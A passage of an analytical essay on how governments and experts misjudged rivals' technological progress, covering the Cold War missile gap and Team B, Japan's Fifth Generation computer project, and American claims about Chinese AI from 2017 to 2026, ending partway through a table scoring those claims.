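Analysts therefore relied on what they thought the Soviet Union would want. They estimated how many missiles it would need to destroy American bomber bases and other targets, and how quickly it could build them. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a better one. The SS-6 was good for launching satellites but was a poor weapon, because it was huge and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts could not have discovered that decision just by being more honest, although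 they might have given the possibility more weight. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions. Their ICBM estimates were more accurate, though their estimates of medium-range missiles were poor.

The analysts could have handled the lack of observed launch sites better. According to the CIA's later review, they reasoned that the absence of firm evidence of deployment did not mean that there was no deployment. That is true, but the absence was still some evidence against deployment, and such evidence is stronger against a large force than a small one. Suppose that 200 launchers are spread across 25 sites, eight to a site, and that photographs cover a fifth of the likely territory. If the sites are scattered at random and easy to recognise, the chance of missing all 25 is 0.8 to the power of 25, or about 0.4%. A force of eight launchers at one site would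 be missed 80% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore about 200 times as likely with the smaller force.

The real odds were much less clear-cut, because U-2 routes weren't random and analysts did not yet know what a finished Soviet launch site looked like. But the principle holds, and the Army's intelligence chief applied it in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

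### How the error ended

In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. That mission covered more territory than all 24 U-2 flights. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even so, a 1961 memo published by the State Department shows that American agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125.

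By September the satellites had photographed enough of the country to identify real launch sites and rule out many suspected ones. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. For mid-1963 the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers and the Air Force about 250. The actual number was 91. With better evidence, the agencies produced a good forecast two years ahead. The Air Force cut its forecast by more than half, but it was still far too high.

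Two earlier attempts to check the estimates without new photographs had mixed results. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, President Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap. The aide found that the old estimates had rested on false assumptions about production. Reviewing a forecaster's record takes little work, and this review made Eisenhower more willing to resist the new alarm.

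Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, tested whether their conclusions about the danger to American bombers would hold if the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than forecast. This is good practice, but RAND received its intelligence from the Air Force. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested 250 or 150 missiles instead of 500, and they had no way of knowing that other agencies expected 50.

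### When the estimates ran low

Albert Wohlstetter, one of the RAND analysts, had added to the alarm with a 1959 article on the vulnerability of American bombers. In 1974 he compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. His finding challenged a common belief that American exaggeration had driven the arms race.

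The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, broadly agrees. It reports that analysts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. The error was smaller in proportion because the force was much larger by then. An error of 146 launchers was more than 36 times the actual force when the Soviet Union had four, but would have been about a tenth of the 1,450 it had in 1971.

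An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, arguing that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the government's worst case, and that officials tended to treat the worst case as the likely one. Both sides could be right. If the central forecast had been 300 launchers and the worst case 500, and the Soviet Union had built 400, the forecast would have been too low and the worst case too high. The two sides also chose different periods, with Wohlstetter's evidence coming from the 1960s and the article's twenty years including the missile gap.

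The timing of the forecasts doesn't fit the idea that analysts guessed low in the 1960s because guessing high had embarrassed them. If that were the reason, their forecasts should have dropped below the truth soon after the great correction of September 1961, when the embarrassment was fresh. But the forecast for mid-1963 was accurate, and two years after the correction analysts were still guessing high. In an October 1963 estimate, published by the State Department, they expected 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965, including 20 to 25 at the test range. Garthoff gives the actual number as 209.

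The underestimates came later, after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964 and the new leaders spent heavily on both nuclear and conventional forces. The CIA's history attributes the error to a failure to see what sacrifices those leaders would make to match or exceed the United States. An essay from the Wilson Center also dates the problem to the mid-1960s, when the Soviet arsenal grew unexpectedly. Overcorrection may have made analysts slower to notice, but the error can be explained without it. Satellites could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had and which ones it was building, but analysts still had to make assumptions about Soviet aims to predict what its leaders would order three years later. In the 1960s, the CIA's analysts assumed that Soviet leaders could not realistically hope for a decisive lead.

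### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, saw the low forecasts as a sign of complacency. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for a rival analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

Three outside panels examined Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panel on strategic objectives became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it. In its full report, the panel acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately picked members known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

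Team B's instructions were also one-sided. According to the abridged text in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), the team was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates allowed. No panel was asked to make the case that they were less ambitious. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, being assigned a side shifted people's own views towards it, and Team B's members already held the view they were to argue for.

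The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the military, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and used détente and arms talks to compete. It warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. It blamed the official estimates' errors mainly on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as one does oneself. The panel argued that because American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, American analysts supposed that Soviet officials did too. It also thought analysts relied too heavily on satellite photographs and intercepted signals and paid too little attention to Soviet doctrine.

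Team B also accused the drafters of something close to motivated reasoning. It argued that they sometimes played down the Soviet build-up because they knew what it implied for détente and arms control, though it did not allege that anyone had ordered them to. This is plausible, but the timing only partly fits. The first serious underestimates came before formal arms talks began in 1969, although officials had been preparing for the talks.

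Team B can reasonably be defended. The forecasts of the 1960s had been too low, and the CIA's own history attributes this to misjudging how much Soviet leaders would give up for military strength, which is close to what Team B alleged. An agency that seeks consensus can also benefit from a group whose job is to attack that consensus, even a one-sided group, as long as readers know it is one-sided. The preface to Team B's report described it as one part of an experiment in competitive analysis. The National Institute for Public Policy, which republished the report, credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American judgments of adversaries.

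Knowledge of Soviet doctrine was a less reliable guide than Team B supposed. The February 1960 estimate began by stating that Soviet leaders made decisions in terms of Soviet concepts, not American ones. It discussed the Marxist "relation of forces" at length and explained that Soviet thinkers did not separate military from political power. It then forecast at least 35 times as many missiles as the Soviet Union had. Team B's summary of past errors covered the estimates from 1962 to 1975, so it left out the earlier years, when analysts had reasoned from Soviet ambitions and greatly overestimated Soviet missile numbers.

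Team B's forecasts tended to be too high where they could be checked. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States as a whole seriously overestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1970s, and that the period of American weakness many people feared never existed. The paper notes that some official projections were also pessimistic, giving the Soviet Union 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, although it was adding about 500 a year.

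The panel's most criticised argument concerned submarines. Its members believed that the Soviet Union was working hard on ways to detect American submarines other than by sound. They found no evidence that it had deployed such a system, but they thought this absence was difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed.

A hidden system was possible, but failing to find it could not make it more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that it exists. If a search would find it nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 9%. If a search would find it only one time in ten, because the Soviet Union is good at hiding things, the estimate should fall to about 47%. Better concealment makes the search less informative, but finding nothing never raises the estimate, because a search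 is at least as likely to find nothing when the system doesn't exist as when it does. Team B could have cited Soviet research to defend a high estimate, but not the failure to find a system.

Team B treated Soviet caution similarly. Caution might seem to be evidence against an aggressive leadership, but the panel attributed it mostly to the Soviets' realistic view of the balance of power and expected it to fade as that balance shifted in their favor. This explanation might have been right, but if aggression and restraint both support the same conclusion, it is hard to imagine what Soviet leaders could have done to change the panel's mind.

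For this reason the exercise could not settle the argument that prompted it. Satellite photographs had settled the missile gap dispute because it was about a number, which they could supply. Team B was arguing mainly about Soviet intentions, and explicitly left aside whether the Soviet Union would succeed. The panel and the CIA had not agreed beforehand which observations would favour each side, as participants in an adversarial collaboration would. They could have done so for some questions, such as how many Backfires the Soviet Union would build or how accurate its missiles would be. When 1983 passed without a crisis on the scale Team B had feared, its critics could call this a failed prediction, while its defenders could credit the American military build-up.

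### The missile gap as an analogy for AI

Several writers have compared present fears about Chinese AI with the missile gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* argues that experts have raced against rivals who were not racing, citing the missile gap and the German atomic bomb that American scientists feared during the Second World War. In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), Christopher Mouton lists an "artificial intelligence gap" among modern successors to the Cold War gaps and warns against treating every difference between the United States and China as a mortal danger.

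Both are right that people can be more alarmed than the evidence justifies. But the missile gap covers only the first four years of this history. Anyone who concluded from it in 1961 that the Soviet threat was always exaggerated would have been badly prepared for the build-up that followed.

The comparison is also weakest on how to correct an error. An ICBM needed a launch site, which a satellite could photograph. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but the pictures don't show how many models are inside or how good they are. The Bulletin article notes that software may be harder to verify than earlier military technology, and cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a country could easily fake progress. AI is easier to assess in one respect, because anyone can test a released model, whereas no American analyst had ever seen a Soviet ICBM up close. But a laboratory can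 keep its best model to itself, as the Soviet Union kept its missiles, and outsiders then have to estimate the model's abilities without testing it.

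## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response

Soviet secrecy explains much of the mistaken belief in a missile gap, but people can also overrate a rival that publishes its plans. In October 1981 Japanese officials and scientists invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear about a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. The news helped persuade the American and British governments to spend large sums on AI and computing. By 1992 the Japanese programme had produced fast experimental machines that hardly anyone outside research used.

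### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) called the programme the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. JIPDEC (1982), a government-backed computing body, published the plans in English. The planners expected the machines to understand speech and everyday language, to learn, and to translate, with intelligence that would "approach that of a human being". They expected the machines to be in wide use in the 1990s. They also wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries, and that the project would give it bargaining power.

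The engineering target was narrower. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist on the project, who described the aim as a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Ann is Carl's grandmother because Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's mother.

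MITI's researchers bet on logic programming and parallel processing. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. In parallel processing, many processors work at once, whereas most computers of the time took one step after another. The two technologies seemed to suit each other because a parallel machine can try several rules at the same time.

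Logic programming and parallel processing were hard to combine in practice. Prolog, the logic language the researchers chose first, had no good way to coordinate simultaneous work, so they designed another, KL1. When several rules might apply, a Prolog program tries one and goes back to try the next if it fails. A KL1 program commits to one rule and drops the rest. This makes the work easier to divide among processors, but it gives up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

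The work began in April 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 young researchers from electronics firms and national laboratories.

### The alarm and the money

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. In an extract printed in the magazine *Creative Computing* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they called knowledge "the miracle product" and wrote that Japan planned to use intelligent machines to sell it as other countries sell energy. They thought that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, and that by the mid-1990s it might have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world". They urged the United States to respond at once.

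Newspapers repeated the forecast. In August 1983, a Christian Science Monitor reviewer wrote in *The great race* that Fuchi's 40 researchers would introduce reasoning machines within ten years if the project stayed on schedule.

American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas, in response to the Japanese project, according to a 1992 New York Times story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, a plan for about £350 million of research, of which the government was to pay £200 million.

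The largest response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. Its Strategic Computing programme was a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the programme. It included robotic vehicles for the Army, battle management software for the Navy and a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots. The reporter Lloyd Schwartz wrote that its funding would rise from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal 1985.

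These sums were large compared with Japan's. MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years of its project, or roughly $33 million at the exchange rate then. Strategic Computing's budget for fiscal 1984 and 1985 alone was more than four times as much. The Japanese figure excludes whatever the companies spent on their own related work, but the American figure also excludes MCC and the research budgets of firms such as IBM.

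### What existed by 1992

In October 1989, seven years into the project, its researchers showed American scientists a machine that had 16 processors and could not talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The researchers said they had a 64-processor version that was too heavy to bring. Fuchi told reporters the main goal was now parallel processing rather than language, and progress towards it was "very satisfactory". American experts at the demonstration were impressed.

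The final machines were much better. The Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum lists five models, including one with 512 processors. Feigenbaum himself, writing with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), reported a speed of 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the target range.

| | Plan in 1981 and 1982 | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
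| Processors | 1,000 | 512 |
| Inferences per second | 100 million to 1 billion | 150 million |
| Everyday speech and language | Central to the machines' purpose | Research programs only |
| Use | Widespread in the 1990s | Demonstrations |

Feigenbaum and Shrobe explained that Japan's computer makers became disenchanted because the project produced few applications useful to customers and relied on a programming language outside the mainstream. Much of the software also needed the project's own special machines, and ordinary computers were improving so quickly that they soon outperformed such hardware. MITI paid for two more years of work, partly to move the software to ordinary computers. In June 1992 the government offered to give the software away. Fuchi told the New York Times that people were criticising the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

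Scientists who evaluated the project were kinder. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, argued in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the public had mistaken a long-term vision for the project's final targets. He put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero" but expected it to grow. He praised the researchers for using one language, KL1, to design both hardware and software. The project also trained many engineers and raised the standing of Japanese computer science.

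Bibel had a point, because the project had a target of 1,000 processors from the start, and that target did not involve human intelligence. But JIPDEC's planners had also said the machines would handle speech, learn and translate, so foreign readers reasonably expected them to. The planners correctly predicted that people would want computers to do these things, but they were wrong about the method and the timing. Computers now do all of them, mostly with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

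### Who gained from the alarm

Feigenbaum had an obvious stake. In an October 1983 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. Feigenbaum was also a leader in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis, and he was asking the government to spend more on that kind of work.

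Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book *The Fifth Generation* contains some signs of motivated reasoning. When they visited ICOT, the project's research center, in August 1982, they found 40 researchers sharing a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals. Some of the researchers came from firms that expected the project to embarrass Japan and had joined only under pressure from MITI. The hardware team already thought its two-year schedule was reckless when Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, angrily told it to aim for a year and a half.

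A sceptic could have made a good case from these facts. Feigenbaum and McCorduck attributed the dissent partly to discomfort with an unstructured office, and treated Fuchi's demands as signs of a daring leader ("If it can be done, Fuchi will do it"). If they had found a room full of new computers, they would presumably have treated that as a reason for alarm too. Still, they reported the awkward facts, which they would have had reason to leave out if they were exaggerating on purpose.

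Feigenbaum's alarm may have come more from his faith in expert systems than from any bias about Japan. He expected them to transform every economy, and anyone who believes that will see danger in a rival that takes them seriously. If so, his error was about the technology, and he would have overrated a similar American project too. His faith may itself have been motivated, since he had built a career on expert systems, but the book doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. After the project ended, he gave a sober account of its failings.

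DARPA's officials also gained. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, write that Robert Kahn, who conceived the American programme, saw it as "a source of patronage for his professional family". Kahn disliked promising particular applications, because research is uncertain. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more willing to make such promises, which made him better at selling the programme in Washington.

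Kahn and Cooper apparently weren't among the people most afraid of Japan, though they should have been if the wish for money had driven that fear. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes Roland as writing that Congress was "more exercised" by the Japanese project than the Reagan administration or the computer community, and it counts Kahn and Cooper in that community. They also didn't rest their case on Japan alone. The summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the official plan, begins with military problems. Kahn and Cooper seem to have used a fear that others felt more strongly, which is opportunism rather than motivated reasoning.

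The people who supplied the evidence also had a reason to make the project sound ambitious. MITI had to negotiate the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, and modest goals would have made that harder. Western readers were therefore judging Japan's future strength partly from what was in effect a funding proposal.

### Reasons for honest alarm

Even members of Congress with no wish to believe the worst had good reasons to worry. Japanese firms had overtaken Western ones in cars and consumer electronics and were doing the same in memory chips, often with MITI's help. In 1982 a reasonable person could have concluded that Western companies were in trouble in any industry MITI targeted.

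That record was less relevant than it looked. Chris Mead, the editor of a newsletter on Japanese technology, told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that MITI's earlier projects had mostly helped Japan catch up, whereas this one was meant to put it ahead. A country that is catching up can copy a working product and concentrate on making it better and cheaper, but the Fifth Generation researchers had nothing to copy.

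Many Western experts also expected the project's technical approach to work. French and British researchers had invented logic programming, and DARPA was also funding parallel computers and AI. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist who lectured at the 1981 conference, wrote in his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the plan was still as relevant as it had been in 1982. When experts on both sides make the same mistake about a technology, their interests are a poor explanation for it.

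Language was another obstacle. Foreigners could read JIPDEC's goals in English, but they needed Japanese to follow most domestic arguments about the project. This is only a partial excuse, because ICOT was unusually open. Its researchers published in international journals and welcomed visitors, some of whom were unimpressed.

### What the sceptics noticed

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Feigenbaum's colleague at Stanford, judged the parts of the project separately in a 1983 draft of his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* for the magazine Reason. He wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would probably succeed, but that giving computers common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

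That question was easy to ask, and McCarthy learned more from the answer than from the published plan. An organisation can announce a goal without assigning anyone to it, and a goal with no staff is unlikely to be met. He also doubted that engineers lent by computer companies for three years were the right people for the problem.

Weizenbaum made a similar forecast for different reasons. He expected Japan to build "some remarkable hardware" within ten years, but not to get far ahead of the machines Americans were designing. He based this on the record of AI researchers rather than on Japan's record in industry, which those who were alarmed had relied on. Two AI researchers had written in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. Such promises had often failed, and he saw no reason to trust them more when they came from Japan.

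Both sceptics had interests that could have biased them. McCarthy worked on common-sense reasoning, wanted more money for basic research and had invented Lisp, the main American rival to Prolog. Weizenbaum objected to military uses of AI, so he had reason to play down a threat that might bring them funding. He also called the ambition to match the whole range of human thought "absurd", a judgment that has held up much less well than his forecast for the decade. Their motives don't make their forecasts less accurate, and McCarthy's rested on facts that anyone could have checked.

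### Goals, spending and working systems

In 1983 American officials knew Japan's goals and could have found out what it was spending, but no finished system existed for them to examine. Goals, spending and finished systems deserve very different weights as evidence.

Announced goals deserve the least weight as evidence that a programme will succeed, because programmes that fail announce bold goals almost as often as those that succeed. Suppose that one ambitious programme in ten succeeds, and that 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures began with bold goals. An announcement of bold goals should then raise the estimated chance of success only from 10% to about 11%. If generous funding is twice as common among the successes, learning of it should raise the estimate further, to 20%. A prototype that does part of the job in an outside test might be ten times as common among the successes,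 which would then raise the estimate to about 71%. These figures are invented and assume that each piece of evidence is independent of the others, but the ranking of the three kinds of evidence is probably right.

Spending is better evidence than promises, because money is harder to produce, but it is easy to misread. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million, which was more than 100 billion yen at the time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The government therefore spent about half of what it had planned in yen, the currency in which it paid its researchers. The dollar totals are close only because the yen had risen so much. The planned sum was not enormous, either. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development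 in 1982, more than three times what the Japanese government planned to spend in ten years. Yet in 1989 the Los Angeles Times was still describing the original plan as a "multibillion-dollar effort".

Working systems are the best evidence of a rival's progress, but a government that waits for them may have little time to respond if the rival succeeds. It can therefore be reasonable to fund some research as insurance, based on the rival's goals and budget, even without believing that the rival is ahead.

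A working system also has to be tested on the ability that people are worried about. The Japanese machines reached their target speed, so an analyst who measured progress in inferences per second would have reported in 1992 that Japan had done what it promised. But Americans had feared machines that could converse, learn and exercise judgment, and inference speed could not show whether Japan was any closer to building them.

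## American claims about Chinese AI, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Like Japan's plan in the 1980s, it announced a goal, which Americans often read as a prediction. Over the next nine years, American executives, officials and researchers made many public claims about China's progress. Some overstated that progress, some understated it, and many were too vague to check. The rest can be checked against two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 and Kimi K3 from July 2026.

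### A Chinese goal becomes an American forecast

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, described the timetable of the Chinese government's AI plan at a conference. "By 2025, they will be better than us," he said, and then added, "The government said that," according to the Military.com report *Google Exec* (2017). The Defense One headline attributed the claim to Schmidt himself: *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Defense One also printed his own forecast, which was that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly".

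The timetable was too optimistic about China. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and cost more than American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Schmidt's own forecast was much more accurate. Its five years ended in November 2022, the month the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies closed much of the gap over the next four years.

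Schmidt had reasons to warn about Chinese AI. He wanted more federal money for basic research and looser immigration rules for scientists. Fortune (2020) reported that he had invested in AI start-ups and held a large stake in Alphabet, and suggested that he and some politicians were stoking fears of China. None of this made his forecast wrong. The exaggeration was in the headline, which presented China's ambition as an American expert's prediction, and that can happen even when the speaker has no motive to exaggerate.

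### Claims that nobody can score

Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the American government, telling intelligence officials that his organisation had to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman gave the public no evidence it could check, though a secret project could have existed.

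The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, wrote in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." No event could show this statement to be wrong, because it is only about how Americans should feel, even though it sounds like a judgment of China's strength.

The word "could" causes a similar problem by making claims hard to test. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, warned that if China were the first to build powerful AI, it "could surpass us economically and militarily". Someone could honestly say this whether they thought the chance was 5% or 60%. Either way, they would look far-sighted if it happened and wouldn't have been wrong if it didn't. The "if" makes the claim even harder to test, because nobody will find out what would have followed unless China builds powerful AI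 first.

Part of the warning can be turned into a question with an answer:

*On 31 December 2027, will a Chinese model have a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every American model?*

The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A speaker who gives a 15% chance of "yes" would have a Brier score of about 0.02 if the answer is no and 0.72 if it is yes. A speaker who gives 60% would score 0.36 if no and 0.16 if yes. The question covers only who builds the best model, so the claim about economic and military power would need separate questions.

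A forecast needs a probability as well as a number and a date. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) stated that it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models. That statement would still be true if the United States did both and led by only four months in 2028.

### People who rated China too low

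Some of the clearest underestimates came from people who wanted AI development to slow down. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, said on a podcast in about 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another writer claimed that China had neither the resources to compete with the United States to develop AGI nor any interest in doing so. In 2025, after DeepSeek's success, a critic collected predictions like these and asked why the people who made them weren't admitting their mistakes.

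Advocates of slowing AI development may well have had a motive to play down Chinese AI. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States, and that objection is weaker if China is far behind or isn't trying. One participant in the discussion suggested that opponents of a race might be slow to point out facts that would speed it up. Keeping quiet about evidence is different from misjudging it, but either would give readers who rely on these people a biased picture.

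There were also more innocent explanations. Until a few years earlier, little of the best-known AI research had come from China, and hardly anyone in the West had heard of DeepSeek before the end of 2024. Leahy replied that he had described the situation at the time and had since changed his mind. He compared the complaint to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defence of a statement about the present, but people usually mention a risk because of what might happen later.

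The critic's case had a weakness too, because several of the predictions were about whether China's leaders wanted AGI, and the critic treated good Chinese models as proof that they did. As a result, the two sides were arguing about different claims when they tried to find a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's mind. One of the people criticised suggested checking whether a large share of China's computing power was going to a single state-backed project. The critic answered that China had caught up with or without such a project.

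### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like the newest American models, it worked through problems step by step before answering, and it nearly matched them on some tasks. In the panic that followed, Nvidia, the American company that makes most AI chips, lost about $600 billion in market value, according to the Chinese journalist Xie.

Much of the alarm came from a report that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million on training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On Kimi K3* that this was the computing cost of an earlier model, V3, and that people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real costs at about $1.6 billion. Only this larger figure is comparable to an American company's budget.

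R1 also looked better than it was because of how and when it came out. It was free, and users could read its reasoning, which American companies had been hiding. DeepSeek released it quickly and just before a series of American releases. thezvi estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind overall, though closer in some respects, and says that within two weeks it was clear American companies were still ahead.

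The American government could have calmed the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 sooner. In Just Security, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. Meanwhile, investors and members of Congress had to rely on DeepSeek's own figures and on people with something to gain.

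David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had cancelled it on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using new evidence to defend a decision already made. R1 impressed the AI Futures Project, which still held that a shortage of chips would hold China back. The project published a scenario in which China trails by three to six months through 2028, and defended the scenario against readers who thought it underrated China.

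### Kimi K3

By the spring of 2026 American officials were fairly comfortable with their country's lead over China in AI. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that China was catching up quickly, though he put the lead at only three to six months, according to The Edge Singapore. In June Sacks, who had left his White House post, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That month Elon Musk, who owns an AI company that competes with Anthropic, guessed that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's new Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, Tom's Hardware reported.

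On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). It was also cheaper. Moonshot promised to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so others could run it on their own computers. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months.

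Moonshot was more modest than the headline, saying that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* noted. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American governments published their own test results quickly this time. Their testers found that K3 was far behind the best American models at offensive hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported.

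Some people revised their estimates of the gap. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put it at about three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating, and wrote that K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China will take the lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

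Others hardly changed their views. thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and pointed to a preliminary score on Epoch's index that put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Anyone who had extended that trend would have had little reason for surprise. The tech analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction" like the one to DeepSeek (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

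Part of this disagreement may come from timing. As thezvi points out, China looks one day further behind for every day it doesn't release a new model. Suppose a new Chinese model comes out every six months and matches an American model that is four months old. The measured gap is then four months on release day and almost ten months on the day before the next release. An official who says "nine months" and a journalist who says "four" a few weeks later could both be right, even though neither country has sped up.

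Lambert and Mowshowitz also disagree about who is biased. Lambert writes that many of the people leading the discussion have clear incentives to make open models look weaker than they are, since free models reduce what American companies can charge. Mowshowitz writes that many people badly want China to have caught up, either because they favour open models or because they want to argue against regulation. Both incentives exist, and both writers have a stake in their own conclusions. Lambert has built open models and wants them to succeed, while Mowshowitz thinks regulation is needed.

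### Do the errors follow the stakes?

The table lists ten of the claims. When a speaker didn't specify a measure, the verdict depends on which measure the reader chooses. People still disagreed about how to measure the gap in late 2026.

| Date | Claim | Speaker's stake | Date or measure given? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Schmidt: American lead will last five years, then China will "catch up extremely quickly" | AI investments; wanted research funding | Date only | Roughly right |
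| 2017 | Altman: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Wanted billions from the government | Neither | No public evidence |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI: China's progress "should concern all Americans" | Chair and other members came from the industry | Neither | Cannot be scored |
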